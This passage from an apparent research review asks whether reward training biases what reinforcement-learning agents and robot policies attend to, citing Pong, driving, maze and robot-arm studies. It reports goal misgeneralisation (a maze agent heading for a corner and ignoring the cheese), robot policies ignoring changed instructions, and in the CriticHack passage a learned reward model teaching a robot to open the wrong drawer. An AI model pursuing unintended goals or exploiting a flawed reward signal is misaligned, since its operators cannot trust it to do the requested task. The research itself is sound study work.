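The block's value for this image is 0.60 × 0.1 + 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.34, and the cup's is 0.60 × 0.7 + 0.35 × 0.1 = 0.455. If the block scored 0.20 on a second image, its profile value over the two images would be 0.27. Neuron 2 contributes 0.28 of the block's 0.34 in the first image, so it would be a sensible place to intervene later.

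The formula adds up pixels without dividing by an object's size, so an object can score highly because it is large, as the road did in the driving study. To deal with this, Beylier and colleagues compare the same objects across agents with different training, using a fixed set of images in which every object is visible and none overlap. Any difference between the agents must then come from their weights. They also repeated their main findings with other saliency methods. The differences between agents were consistent, even though those methods put more than 60 per cent of the saliency on the background in a version of the game Pong.

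In two of the four learning algorithms that Beylier and colleagues studied, a reward-associated feature could score highly without ever changing an action, because the last hidden layer also feeds the estimate of future reward. The profile also misses anything that is not on the list of objects chosen in advance, such as the distance between two objects. They therefore add behavioural tests, for instance changing the colour of a heavily weighted object and measuring how far the agent's score falls.

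Saliency methods can also fail outright. *ICE* (2026) compared explanations of language models' answers with random ones. For one model on film reviews, the attention-based explanation beat the random ones about 95 per cent of the time. For the older model GPT-2 on another dataset, it beat them only 16 per cent of the time, so choosing at random would have been better. Researchers can't know in advance whether a method will work, so they need to run this comparison for each network and task.

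### Why pooling time steps misleads

Pooling all the attention values an agent produces as it acts can reverse a correlation that holds within each episode. In an invented example, a driving policy gives other cars 10, 11 and 12 per cent of its attention at three moments in a quiet drive, when the collision risk is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. In a busy drive, it gives them 4, 5 and 6 per cent when the risk is 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The correlation between risk and attention is 1 within each drive, but pooling the six moments gives a rank correlation of −0.54, because the busy drive has more risk and less attention to other cars overall.

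Benabdelouahad and colleagues ran into a milder version of this problem. They tested whether a policy paid more attention to other road users as collision risk rose, using 50 recorded traffic scenarios with 3,676 time steps in total. Pooling all the steps gave a correlation of 0.088. Calculating a correlation for each scenario and averaging over the 31 in which risk varied substantially gave 0.291, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.125 to 0.442. Part of the gap comes from leaving out the other 19 scenarios, where risk hardly changed.

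They averaged the correlations with the Fisher z-transform, which converts each correlation ρ into

z = ½ ln[(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)]

and converts the average z back into a correlation at the end. The reason is that correlations cannot go above 1, so their scale is squeezed near the ends. A correlation near 0.9 has a much smaller sampling error than one near 0.1. After the transform, the error variance is about 1/(n − 3) for n time steps, whatever the size of the correlation. Correlations of 0.9 and 0.1 become z-values of 1.47 and 0.10, which average 0.79 and convert back to 0.66. A plain average would give 0.5.

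The 1/(n − 3) formula assumes that time steps are independent, but steps a tenth of a second apart are not. The reported share of individual correlations that were statistically significant, 81 per cent, is therefore probably too high. The researchers did rule out the simple explanation that risky moments just have more cars in view, since controlling for the number of road users lowered the correlation only from 0.262 to 0.247.

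A difference in attention between two policies may also come from a difference in scenes, because each policy's driving determines what it sees next. Running both policies on the same fixed inputs, as Beylier and colleagues did with their images, avoids this problem.

### Interventions

If the robot arm reaches for the red block instead of the cup, engineers can repaint the block grey and run the same scene again. If the arm then picks up the cup, the block's colour caused the error in that scene, because nothing else changed. Atrey and colleagues point out that blurring or masking pixels in a video game creates images the game could never produce, and a network's response to such images may be meaningless. They changed the state of the game instead and used the game to render the new image. For the same reason, repainting the block is safer than covering it with a black square.

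Researchers swap activations between inputs to find where in the network the colour has its effect. Most of them call this activation patching, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats it as equivalent to an "interchange intervention". Engineers would record the activations from the red-block scene, run the grey-block scene, and overwrite the activations at one layer with the recorded ones. If the arm now reaches for the block, those activations are sufficient to produce the error. The engineers could also copy grey-block activations into the red-block scene. If the arm then goes for the cup, the replaced activations were necessary for the error.

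The two directions can give different results. If either of two pathways can trigger the error, copying one of them into the grey scene will trigger it, but replacing only one in the red scene will change nothing. If the error needs both pathways, copying one will not trigger it, but replacing one will remove it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives an example with three components in a language model. Corrupting any one of them broke the behaviour, but restoring a single neuron brought it back.

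According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a successful swap does not prove that the component is the only cause, and a failed one does not prove that it is irrelevant. Another pathway may carry the same information, or the copied values may clash with the rest of the input. The book recommends also removing the component, testing new inputs, and swapping unrelated activations as a control.

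A more specific intervention cuts one attention pathway. Before the layer converts scores into weights, the engineers set the scores between the position that produces the action and the block's tokens to minus infinity. The block's weight becomes zero, and the other weights grow so that they still sum to 1. With the weights from the earlier example, 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, cutting the first leaves about 0.73 and 0.27. If the arm then picks up the cup, the error depended on reading from the block at that point. If it doesn't, information about the block may still have arrived through other tokens that already carried it. The cut also gives the cup more attention, which might help the arm even if the block was never a distraction. Cutting the pathway from an unrelated object shows how large this side effect is.

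Researchers can also try to remove a feature from the activations. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying networks that score other networks' output, warns that setting activations to zero puts a network in states outside its normal range. A fall in performance could then reflect general damage. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, lists gentler replacements, such as average values or values from another input. It also describes swapping only the part of the activations thought to encode one feature. For the arm, this would ideally change how the network represents the block's redness but not its shape or position, provided researchers have found the right part.

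Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that even a clean result from an intervention supports claims only about its effect on the inputs tested. If changing some activations makes a language model refuse more requests, that doesn't show that they are the model's only mechanism for refusing, or that the effect will hold for new kinds of request. The same limit applies to experiments that swapped activations in a maze-solving network and cut pathways in robot policies.

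### A full test

A test for reward-driven attentional bias can follow the human experiment closely. Engineers start with a policy that controls a robot arm and can already pick up objects on command, and make many copies of it. They train half the copies by rewarding them for picking up coloured blocks, shown one at a time beside a grey object. Red and green blocks appear equally often, but picking up one colour earns a reward of 1 and the other 0.2. The colour with the higher reward varies between copies.

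The other half train on the same scenes without reward, by copying demonstrations in which red and green are picked up equally often. This group corresponds to the people whom Anderson and colleagues paid a flat fee. Because the two groups differ in training method, the low-reward colour provides a second comparison.

The engineers then stop all training and tell every copy to pick up the blue cup. Each scene also contains a block, placed out of the way, which is red, green or a colour neither group has trained on. The scenes come in matching sets that differ only in the block's colour. The engineers also test the original policy on these scenes.

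The size of the bias is the extra failure rate caused by the high-reward colour in the rewarded group, minus the extra failure rate it causes in the unrewarded group. Suppose the rewarded copies fail 12 per cent of the time with that colour and 5 per cent with the new one, while the unrewarded copies fail 8 and 5 per cent of the time. The bias is then 7 − 3 = 4 percentage points, and the other 3 points of distraction occur even without reward. Having an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 4-point bias at the usual 5 per cent threshold requires about 1,350 independent scenes for each of the four failure rates.

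Testing on more scenes cannot make up for testing too few copies of the network. Reward-driven capture varies from person to person, and Anderson and colleagues found more of it in people with less visual working memory (a correlation of about −0.47). Networks trained from different random starting points may vary too, so testing a single copy would be like running the human experiment on one participant.

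In the last stage, the engineers take scenes where the arm reached for the high-reward block and replace the block's activations with those from the matching new-colour scene. As a control, they make the same swap for an unrelated object. They should use one set of scenes to choose which activations to swap and another to test the swap.

Evidence for the bias would be strong if the high-reward colour caused more failures than the low-reward one, if this pattern reversed in copies with the opposite rewards, and if it was weaker or absent in the unrewarded copies and the original policy. The swap should also restore the correct action more often than the control swap. High attention or saliency for the block would help locate the effect but would not be necessary.

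Other results would point to different explanations. Equal distraction in both groups would suggest that practice or imitation caused it, and equal distraction in the original policy would suggest that earlier training did. If the arm often failed even with the new colour, it might be bad at following the command. If the block received much more attention but caused no extra failures, the third condition would not hold.

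A null result would need careful interpretation, because a distractor can't noticeably lower the success rate of a policy that succeeds almost every time. The effect in people appeared in response times and not in errors, so the engineers should also look for smaller effects, such as a longer path to the cup or a higher probability of moving towards the block. For a language model, they could measure the distraction rate, which is how often the model responds to the distractor instead of the request.

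## Does the reward decide what a reinforcement-learning agent looks at?

Nobody seems to have run that full test on a reinforcement-learning agent, but several groups have changed an agent's reward and measured what it attends to afterwards. Reward clearly has a large influence on attention, but it isn't the only influence. Agents that play the same game with the same rewards can rely on different objects, and in one experiment agents kept attending to a ball that never gave them any reward.

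### Two balls in Pong

The clearest evidence comes from Pong, a game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth and a player scores by getting the ball past the opponent. Beylier and colleagues built three versions of the game that look almost the same but reward different things.

| Version | Second ball | How the second ball moves | What the second ball pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single ball | No | – | – |
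| Distractor | Yes | Bounces off the walls and both paddles | Nothing |
| Dual | Yes | Bounces off the walls and the agent's paddle, but passes through the opponent's | +1 for each hit, −1 for each miss |

In every version, the agent earns a point when the first ball gets past the opponent and loses a point when it misses that ball. In the versions with two balls, both start from the middle of the screen in the same horizontal direction, one going up and the other down, so the agent has to choose which to go for first. In the dual version, the second ball is probably the easier source of reward, because the agent earns a point just by hitting it back. To score with the first ball, the agent has to beat an opponent whose paddle the program keeps level with that ball.

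Beylier and colleagues trained 50 agents on each version and computed each agent's attention profile, which gives every object's share of influence on the network's output. Agents trained on the distractor version attended more to the first ball, while those trained on the dual version attended more to the second. Three other saliency methods showed the same preferences, though less sharply.

To test the difference between the two groups, the researchers calculated the distance between the profiles of every pair of agents, 4,950 pairs in all, and ranked the distances from smallest to largest. The separation between the groups is then

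R = (average rank of pairs from different versions − average rank of pairs from the same version) / (number of pairs / 2)

R is close to 0 if the version makes no difference, and 1 if every pair from different versions is further apart than every pair from the same version. R was 0.97. Because R uses only ranks, a small but very reliable difference could also score highly, but here the difference was big enough to reverse which ball came first.

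The reported p-value of 0.01 understates the strength of the evidence. The test randomly shuffled the version labels 99 times and counted how often the shuffled labels gave an R as high as the real labels did, which never happened. *permApprox* (2026) explains that such a test with B shuffles can only give multiples of 1/(B + 1), so 99 shuffles cannot give a p-value below 0.01. More shuffles would probably have produced a smaller one.

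The researchers gave 20 agents from each version 100 trials in which they could reach either ball but not both. The agents usually played the ball they attended to most.

Beylier and colleagues also trained 20 new agents per version with the balls' colours swapped, and the attention pattern stayed the same. This makes a built-in preference for one colour unlikely, but the check is limited because the software converts each frame to greyscale before the network receives it. By the usual conversion formula, the white ball has a brightness of 236 out of 255 and the yellow one about 226, so the agents probably told the balls apart mainly by their movement.

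The main weakness of the comparison is that the second ball's movement changed along with its reward. The ball passes through the opponent's paddle in the dual version but bounces off it in the distractor version. A version in which the ball passes through the paddle but earns no reward would separate the two effects. Reward is still the more likely cause, since movement alone gives an agent no reason to chase the second ball.

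### The ball that never paid

Agents trained on the distractor version kept giving some attention to the second ball, and they sometimes played it in the choice trials, although it had never brought them any reward or penalty. The likely reason is that the balls look nearly identical in greyscale, so a network that has learned to detect the rewarded ball will tend to respond to the other one too. Tracking the second ball may help the agent tell the two apart. Agents also lost no reward by attending to the second ball, unless chasing it made them miss the first.

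The ball's size and speed also affected the profiles. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the ball's size, networks attended to it more even before training. When they made the ball faster, trained agents attended more to their own paddle, probably because the game was harder. Each of these settings had only three agents.

An object that was never paired with reward can also hurt performance if it looks enough like the target. Selder, Beylier and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Bias in Simulated Users*, trained 247 networks to point at or follow a target with a simulated human arm. Some scenes contained a distractor of the same shape. When the distractor stood still, performance fell as its brightness approached the target's. When it moved, its brightness hardly mattered, because motion gave the network another way to tell the two apart. The researchers trained most configurations only once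 and tested pointing on 20 trials per agent, so individual results are noisy, but the pattern holds across many configurations.

These agents did badly because they could not distinguish the target from the distractor, which an observer could easily mistake for attraction to the distractor. A test of reward-driven bias therefore needs an unrewarded distractor that resembles the target as closely as the rewarded one does.

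### The same points but different attention

If reward alone decided what agents attend to, agents trained on the same game should attend to the same things. Beylier and colleagues trained ten agents for each combination of four learning algorithms and four Atari games, using the same network design for all of them. Two of the algorithms, DQN and QR-DQN, are value-based, meaning they learn to predict the future reward from each action and choose the action with the highest predicted reward. The other two, A2C and PPO, adjust the policy directly.

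In Breakout, all the agents first shifted their attention from the bricks and the score display to the ball and the paddle, before their scores noticeably improved. The value-based agents later shifted back to the bricks, which ended up with about 60 per cent of their attention, compared with about 20 per cent for A2C and PPO. Skill does not explain this gap, because QR-DQN scored about 400 points, as did A2C and PPO. DQN scored only about 200.

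When the researchers then changed the colour of the bricks, the value-based agents lost nearly all their points at some stages of training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the score display and the colour of the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

The value-based agents failed because they depended on the bricks looking a particular way. Their failure could look like attentional capture by reward, since hitting the bricks earns the points, but all four algorithms received the same points for the same bricks. The bricks were also part of the task, so they did not distract these agents from it.

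Part of the difference comes from the replay buffer, a store of past experience that value-based algorithms reuse during training. Agents trained with large buffers put about 60 per cent of their attention on the bricks, while those with small buffers put closer to 25 per cent there. DQN agents with small buffers also coped better with recoloured bricks, though the link was weaker for QR-DQN and each setting had only three agents. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) had found a related pattern in Breakout, where agents with the smallest buffer focused less on the tunnel, a gap at the side of the wall that lets the ball bounce behind the bricks and score quickly.

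A2C and PPO may not be robust to much more than recoloured bricks. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested agents on altered versions of 17 Atari games. Most changes simplified the game, for example by stopping the traffic on a road the player has to cross. Both value-based and policy-based agents performed worse overall, and network design mattered more than the choice of algorithm.

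Blüml and colleagues also describe an earlier finding that trained Pong agents use the opponent's paddle to work out the height of the ball, because the opponent follows the ball. The agents play worse when researchers hide the opponent or change how it moves. Saliency maps highlight the ball and both paddles, which wrongly suggests that the agents follow the whole game. In Beylier and colleagues' two-ball experiment, the opponent follows the first ball exactly, so agents could have used the same shortcut and relied on the first ball much more than its own share of attention suggests.

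### Comparisons with human gaze

Researchers had linked reward to agents' attention before the Pong experiment. In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared the saliency maps of PPO agents with the gaze of people playing the same six Atari games. They used eye-tracking data from skilled players who had time to examine each frame. They also trained a separate network to predict human gaze on screens that only the agents had reached.

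The correlation between agent and human maps was 0.170 before training and 0.320 afterwards. The agents' scores rose as their maps became more human-like, with an average correlation of 0.81 across games. Guo and colleagues concluded that image features drive attention early on, and that reward then makes reward-associated objects more salient and irrelevant ones less so. Their data fit this account, but they had no agents that learned the games without reward, so they could not separate the effect of reward from the effect of learning to play.

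One experiment kept the game the same but changed how much future rewards counted. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies a reward that arrives k steps in the future by γ^k, where γ, the discount factor, is below 1. With γ = 0.9, a point 50 steps away is worth about 0.005 now. With γ = 0.99 it is worth about 0.6, and with γ = 0.9999 nearly the full point. In Breakout, agents trained with γ = 0.9 attended mainly to the ball, while those trained with γ = 0.9999 focused on the number of lives left.

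In Seaquest, a submarine game, agents with γ = 0.99 attended to the oxygen gauge when an enemy was approaching. Agents with γ = 0.9 attended to the enemy and scored 15 per cent more. This comes closer than the Breakout result to showing that attending to the wrong thing at the wrong time lowers an agent's score. But the submarine needs oxygen, so attending to the gauge may not have been a mistake. Changing γ also affects everything an agent learns, so something other than attention may have lowered the score.

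Gaze is an incomplete measure of human attention because, as Krauss and Yairi (2025) point out in *Revealing Human Attention Patterns from Gameplay Analysis for Reinforcement Learning*, eye tracking misses objects that people follow at the edge of their vision or hold in memory. They trained a network to find the parts of the screen that best predicted a player's next move, for both people and agents. The resulting human attention maps were sparser than the agents' maps and closer to maps based on gaze. That fits with the agents' attention to the unrewarded ball in Pong, since a network has no capacity limit that forces it to ignore things.

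### Three rewards for a driving policy

Benabdelouahad and colleagues studied the effect of reward in a more realistic setting, using simulated driving policies with the same network design and training data. The basic reward only penalises collisions, leaving the road and running red lights. The navigation reward adds a penalty for leaving the planned route and a bonus for making progress. The full reward adds a bonus for comfort, a penalty for speeding and a penalty for getting close to a collision:

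proximity penalty = 0.2 × max(0, 1 − T / 1.5)

Here T is the estimated time to collision in seconds, so the penalty applies only when a collision is less than 1.5 seconds away.

| Policy | Scenarios tested | Attention to the route | Attention to the road | Attention to other road users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3 | 7.1% | 63.2% | – |
| Navigation | 50 | 33.5% | 42.7% | 4.2% |
| Full | 50 | 16.4% | 52.1% | 5.6% |

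An even spread of attention across the input tokens would give the route 3.6 per cent. The basic policy gave the route about twice that share, even though it received no reward for following it. The navigation policy gave the route more than nine times the even share. One would expect this if reward determines what a policy attends to.

The drop from 33.5 to 16.4 per cent is harder to explain, because the navigation and full rewards contain the same navigation terms in Benabdelouahad and colleagues' formulas, although they present route attention as rising with the navigation reward. The full reward gives the policy more things to monitor, so competition for attention could account for the drop.

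The two policies may also have been trained with different penalties for leaving the route. Benabdelouahad and colleagues give the penalty as 0.2 for both. But the navigation policy came from Charraut, Tournaire and colleagues (2025), who built the simulator *V-Max*, and their paper gives its penalty as 0.6. If 0.6 is right, the full reward added new terms and also weakened the incentive to follow the route, and either change could have halved the attention.

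The small number of networks is a bigger problem. The accuracy figures for each reward come from three training runs, but the attention figures come from a single network per reward. All three of these networks started from the same random seed, so it is unclear whether the differences would appear with another seed. The Pong experiment is much stronger in this respect, with 50 agents per version.

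The 7.1 per cent figure is especially uncertain because it comes from three scenarios with 157 time steps in total. The basic policy crashed in two of them, but policies with this reward complete about 97 per cent of scenarios safely, so those three were probably not typical. The policies also drive differently, so they encounter different scenes. In Charraut and colleagues' tests, policies scored 79 for progress with the basic reward and 165 with the navigation reward, compared with about 97 for human drivers.

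The second main finding is that the full policy attends more to other road users than the navigation policy does, even when the proximity penalty is zero. Benabdelouahad and colleagues compared the two policies in calm periods, when the nearest collision was more than 2.4 seconds away. They report an average gap of 151 per cent. The full policy attended more to other road users from the first moment of the drive, which they call a "vigilance prior".

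That average covers only the 16 scenarios, out of 26 with enough calm time, in which the full policy attended more. In the other 10, the gap was absent or reversed. If each policy were equally likely to attend more in any scenario, the full policy would do so in 16 or more of the 26 about 16 per cent of the time. Percentage increases also exaggerate gaps between small numbers. The largest reported increase, 564 per cent, was a rise from 0.6 to 4.2 per cent of attention. In another scenario, attention rose from 7.7 to 14.4 per cent, nearly twice as many percentage points but an increase of only 86 per cent.

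The full reward added three terms at once, so even if the gap is real, the proximity penalty might not be the cause. Habitually watching other cars on a quiet road is also not much of a fault in a driver.

### Which of the four conditions these agents meet

The evidence is strongest for the first condition, that a feature gains its priority through reward. Changing what was rewarded in Pong reversed which ball the agents attended to, consistently across many separately trained agents. The driving study also supports this condition, but only weakly. The closest thing to a control for exposure without reward is the second ball in the distractor version. It drew less attention than the rewarded ball in the dual version, as the condition requires, although the two balls also moved differently.

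None of these studies tests a formerly rewarded feature that has become irrelevant. The bricks, the rewarded ball, the route and the other cars all mattered to the task during testing. The unrewarded ball and the distractors in Selder and colleagues' scenes were irrelevant, but they had never been paired with reward.

The studies also do not show that attending to a rewarded feature makes an agent worse at something else. Recolouring the bricks hurt the agents' performance by changing something they needed, and the choice trials in Pong recorded which ball the agents played but not how the wrong choice affected their performance.

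The Pong agents can't show whether the second ball would distract them from a new task, because they receive only the screen as input and nobody can tell them that the task has changed. Researchers could stop training agents from the dual version, cancel the reward for the second ball and count how many points they lose with the first. But the agents would not know that the rules had changed, so carrying on as before would not be evidence of distraction. This part of the test needs an agent that takes instructions.

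## Do learned attractions override the task an agent is given?

Many robot policies that take written instructions keep doing a familiar task when the instruction changes. But these policies learned by copying demonstrations, so reward did not cause the fault. The best-studied reward-trained agent with a similar fault is an older network that steers a mouse through mazes and receives no instructions.

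### The mouse and the corner

The maze network comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which helped introduce the term in its title. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. The mouse earned a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese, which was always in the top-right corner of the maze during training. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes ignored it and went to the corner, although reaching the corner had never itself earned a reward.

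In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tried to predict when a mouse controlled by a neural network would go to the cheese rather than the corner. The network had been trained with the cheese in the top-right block of five by five squares. They kept 5,239 mazes in which the mouse had to choose at a fork between a path to the cheese and a path to the corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model was right 82.4 per cent of the time using three distances: the straight line from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, and the straight line from the fork to the cheese. The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese as each distance grew.

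An agent that maximises reward has a reason to care how many steps away the cheese is, because later rewards are worth less, but not about the straight-line distance, since the mouse can't walk through walls. Yet the straight-line distance helped to predict the choice even when the number of steps was held constant, so Mini and colleagues concluded that seeing the cheese nearby strengthened its pull. This would resemble capture in people, but the evidence for it is thin. Leaving out the straight-line distance lowered the accuracy of the predictions only from 82.4 to 81.7 per cent. Among 13 networks trained with different cheese regions, it had no effect in three and the opposite effect in one. Leaving out the distance between the cheese and the corner lowered accuracy more, to 75.9 per cent, and the effect of that distance had the same direction in all 13 networks.

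Mini and colleagues then looked inside the network for what draws the mouse to the cheese. One layer about halfway through has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations that roughly maps onto the maze. In 11 of these channels, activations were high where the cheese was. The researchers replaced the activations in these 11 channels with those from a different maze. This changed the most likely action at the fork in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the mouse mostly through the cheese's position. Raising a single activation in one of them often drew the mouse towards the matching spot in the maze.

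A second test gave weaker results. Averaged over every square of 30 mazes, swapping the 11 channels changed the action probabilities by 1.26 per cent when the cheese positions were random and by 0.88 per cent when they matched, so most of the effect did not depend on where the cheese was. Swapping 11 other randomly chosen channels changed the probabilities by 0.54 and 0.60 per cent respectively. Moving the real cheese influenced the mouse more than editing the channels did, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

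These channels explain the mouse's attraction to the cheese, the goal its designers intended. Its attraction to the corner is a better candidate for a bias, but Mini and colleagues understood it less well. Adding a particular set of activations drew the mouse towards the corner, but subtracting the same set did not weaken the attraction.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also saw the attraction to the corner in their own version of the maze, so it is not limited to one network. In both studies, the agents learned only from reward, which fits the first condition for reward-driven attentional bias. But the mouse, like the Pong agents, received no instructions, so these studies show a learned attraction without showing that it can override an instruction.

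### Colour, shape and the random seed

The paper that introduced the maze network also tested which features of a rewarded object attract an agent. The researchers trained a mouse to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time in 102 mazes, apparently preferring the colour of its original goal to the shape.

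Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in this comparison. Shrinking the image to the network's input size made the line invisible about half the time, but the gem only about a fifth of the time. They redrew the objects to remove the difference, simplified the mazes and trained more than 1,000 new agents. Most of the first 100 still preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but many agents chose a green line over a yellow gem.

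The explanation lies in how the network receives the image, as three grids of numbers for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is high in both red and green, so an agent can learn to find the yellow line from either grid and earn the same reward. An agent that relies on the green grid can't detect a red line there, so it goes for the gem. It can detect a green line, which also has the familiar shape. In plain black mazes, agents split roughly evenly between preferring a red line and preferring a green one, and that preference explained 56 per cent of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to a red line.

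These agents differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the particular training mazes. They thus developed different attractions despite identical rewards, so knowing which object was rewarded is not enough to tell which of its features attracts an agent. If a robot arm reaches for red blocks after training, it may be responding to their colour, their shape or their brightness in one camera channel, and a second arm trained the same way may respond to something else.

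### Robots that do the familiar task

Engineers usually build instruction-following robot policies by taking a model already trained to relate images to text and training it further on demonstrations, each paired with a written instruction. Earlier theory predicts that such a policy can ignore the instruction with little loss in performance if the scene alone shows which task to do, and experiments confirm this.

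In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared a policy trained without instructions to one trained normally. They used RoboCasa, a set of simulated household tasks, and LIBERO, a widely used benchmark with four groups of ten tasks.

| Tasks | Success without instructions | Success with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 44.6% | 47.8% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
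| LIBERO Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| LIBERO Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

In the first four rows, a policy that never saw an instruction did almost as well as one that was given instructions. In LIBERO Goal, where several tasks share the same scene, the policy without instructions scored about the same as guessing among ten tasks. The policy with instructions scored 97.4 per cent there, which shows that imitation can produce a policy that uses its instructions if the demonstrations require it.

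Because the comparison involves two separately trained policies, it shows that most of the tasks did not require instructions, but not that a policy trained with instructions goes on to ignore them. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the instruction after training.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, tested a policy that had learned to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and put it in a basket. When they replaced the instruction with a string of random letters, the arm made nearly the same movements and reached for the dressing. When they put a can of soup in the bottle's place, it grasped the soup, and when they removed the bottle, it closed its gripper on empty air.

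The random letters are a vivid example but a poor test, because they don't specify a different task for the familiar one to override. *RageVLA* (2026) also cites a bug report that the benchmark's reworded instructions never reach the policy. If the random letters went through the same code, the arm may have received its usual instruction.

Tests that ask for a different object are more informative. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) replaced the target named in the instruction, and in nearly all attempts the robots still did the original task with the original object. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) measured the effect in a policy named OpenVLA-OFT. Given new instructions in familiar scenes, the policy did what the instruction asked 0.4 per cent of the time and completed the familiar task 78.6 per cent of the time. Some of the new tasks may have been beyond its abilities, which would partly explain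 why it so rarely followed the instruction. But inability cannot explain why it so often completed a task that nobody had requested.

The familiar task was irrelevant to the instruction, and doing it meant failing the requested task, so these robots come close to meeting the second and third conditions.

### Looking at one place and reaching for another

A robot that ignores a changed instruction may have failed to understand it, failed to find the object, or found the object and gone elsewhere. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities in six robot policies, recording where the gripper first closed.

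The first test swapped the positions of the requested object and another object but kept the instruction the same. Five of the six policies went almost exclusively to where the requested object had been in training. The sixth, π0.5, usually went there too, but reached the requested object in 42 of 200 attempts.

The second test kept the scene the same but asked for a different object in it. Three policies, including OpenVLA-OFT, went to the location of the scene's original task, a behaviour Zhang and colleagues call the scene shortcut. The other three, π0.5 and two related policies, mostly went to where the requested object had been during training, even though it was now somewhere else. In this instruction shortcut, the robot does respond to the instruction, but it goes to a location it learned to associate with the object's name.

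Zhang and colleagues then measured attention from the words naming the object to each part of the camera image. When they moved a wine bottle, the share of this attention on its new location rose from 0 to 30 per cent in π0.5. Across nine objects, π0.5's attention to the moved object was on average 6.4 times the image average. In the two related policies it stayed near the image average, so they may have failed to find the object. π0.5 apparently located the object but still reached for the old location most of the time.

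π0.5 may never have used the location it had found, or something else may have outweighed it. To tell which, the researchers cut two pathways, one at a time. In the first, information from the instruction passes to the parts of the network that represent the image, and from there to the parts that produce the movement. In the second, it passes directly to the parts that produce the movement.

For this test, Zhang and colleagues excluded attempts in which the moved object lay at another task's familiar location, because the arm could have arrived there by habit. That left 29 correct reaches out of 200. Cutting the pathway through the image lowered that number to 0. Cutting the direct pathway raised it to 64 and nearly halved the number of times the gripper closed at the old place.

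The rise to 64 is more persuasive than the fall to 0, which might partly reflect general damage to the network. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which disrupting the exchange between image and instruction could badly hurt a policy even on familiar tasks. But damage rarely improves a robot's aim. With the direct pathway cut, π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts in the original scenes, so it had not lost its general ability to reach. The direct pathway must have been pulling the arm towards the old place.

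Cutting the direct pathway more than doubled the correct reaches, but the movement-producing parts of the network attended to the moved object about as much as before. Attention weights would therefore not have revealed the pathway's effect. The cut also probably didn't work just by shifting attention onto the object, as such cuts can. The information the network read from the object had not changed much, but it had less competition from the direct pathway.

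After the cut, 136 of the 200 attempts still had no correct reach. Pathway-separated guidance, which also strengthens the image pathway, helped further, but not with every object. Robots can make the same mistake for different reasons. For barbecue sauce, π0.5's attention showed little preference for the requested item, and neither correction improved its reaching. In π0, one of the related policies, neither cut produced any reaches to the moved object.

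*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) supports the distinction between encoding information and using it to control actions. Simple classifiers could identify the requested target from trained policies' activations with high accuracy, even though the robots picked the wrong object. In some cases, attention from the target's name stayed on the original object after the instruction named a new one. When a policy picks the wrong object, its attention may therefore be on either the wrong object or the right one.

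### A strong pull without reward

All of these robots learned by imitation, so they cannot meet the first condition. The fourth condition, the comparison with unrewarded exposure, matters because exposure without reward was enough for OpenVLA-OFT to do the familiar task 78.6 per cent of the time.

This is a stronger version of Sha and Jiang's result in people, where unpaid practice was enough to make a colour distracting. If a robot trained on reward ignored its instructions as often as one trained by imitation, reward would not be the obvious explanation. The engineers would have to show that reward made the pull of the familiar task stronger than imitation had already made it, which would be hard with a policy that already does that task almost every time.

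### When reward trains the robot

In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) describe earlier agents that learned from reward to follow simple language-like commands. They trained their own agent in a grid world with rewards from a second network, which learned from examples to judge whether the agent had carried out the command. Engineers now use similar networks for robot arms, and a flawed network can teach a robot to reach for the wrong object.

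In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) started with a policy that had learned to open the middle drawer of several and trained copies of it further in simulation. Some copies received rewards from Robometer, a model that scores camera images against the written task, while others received rewards based on whether the simulator recorded that the correct drawer had opened. Before this training, the policy opened the middle drawer 17.2 per cent of the time and the upper one instead 14.1 per cent of the time.

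After training with Robometer, successes rose by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. After training with the simulator's reward, successes rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, within the margin of error. The effect also appeared on a physical arm, which opened the wrong drawer in 24.2 per cent of trials after Robometer training, compared with 10 per cent after training on the simulator's reward and 8.3 per cent before either kind of training.

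The cause is the rule from the two-item example, in which an option gains if its reward is above the average. Luo and colleagues use a version for training that penalises a policy for moving far from its starting behaviour. The new frequency of an outcome c is

p(c) = p₀(c) × M(c) / M

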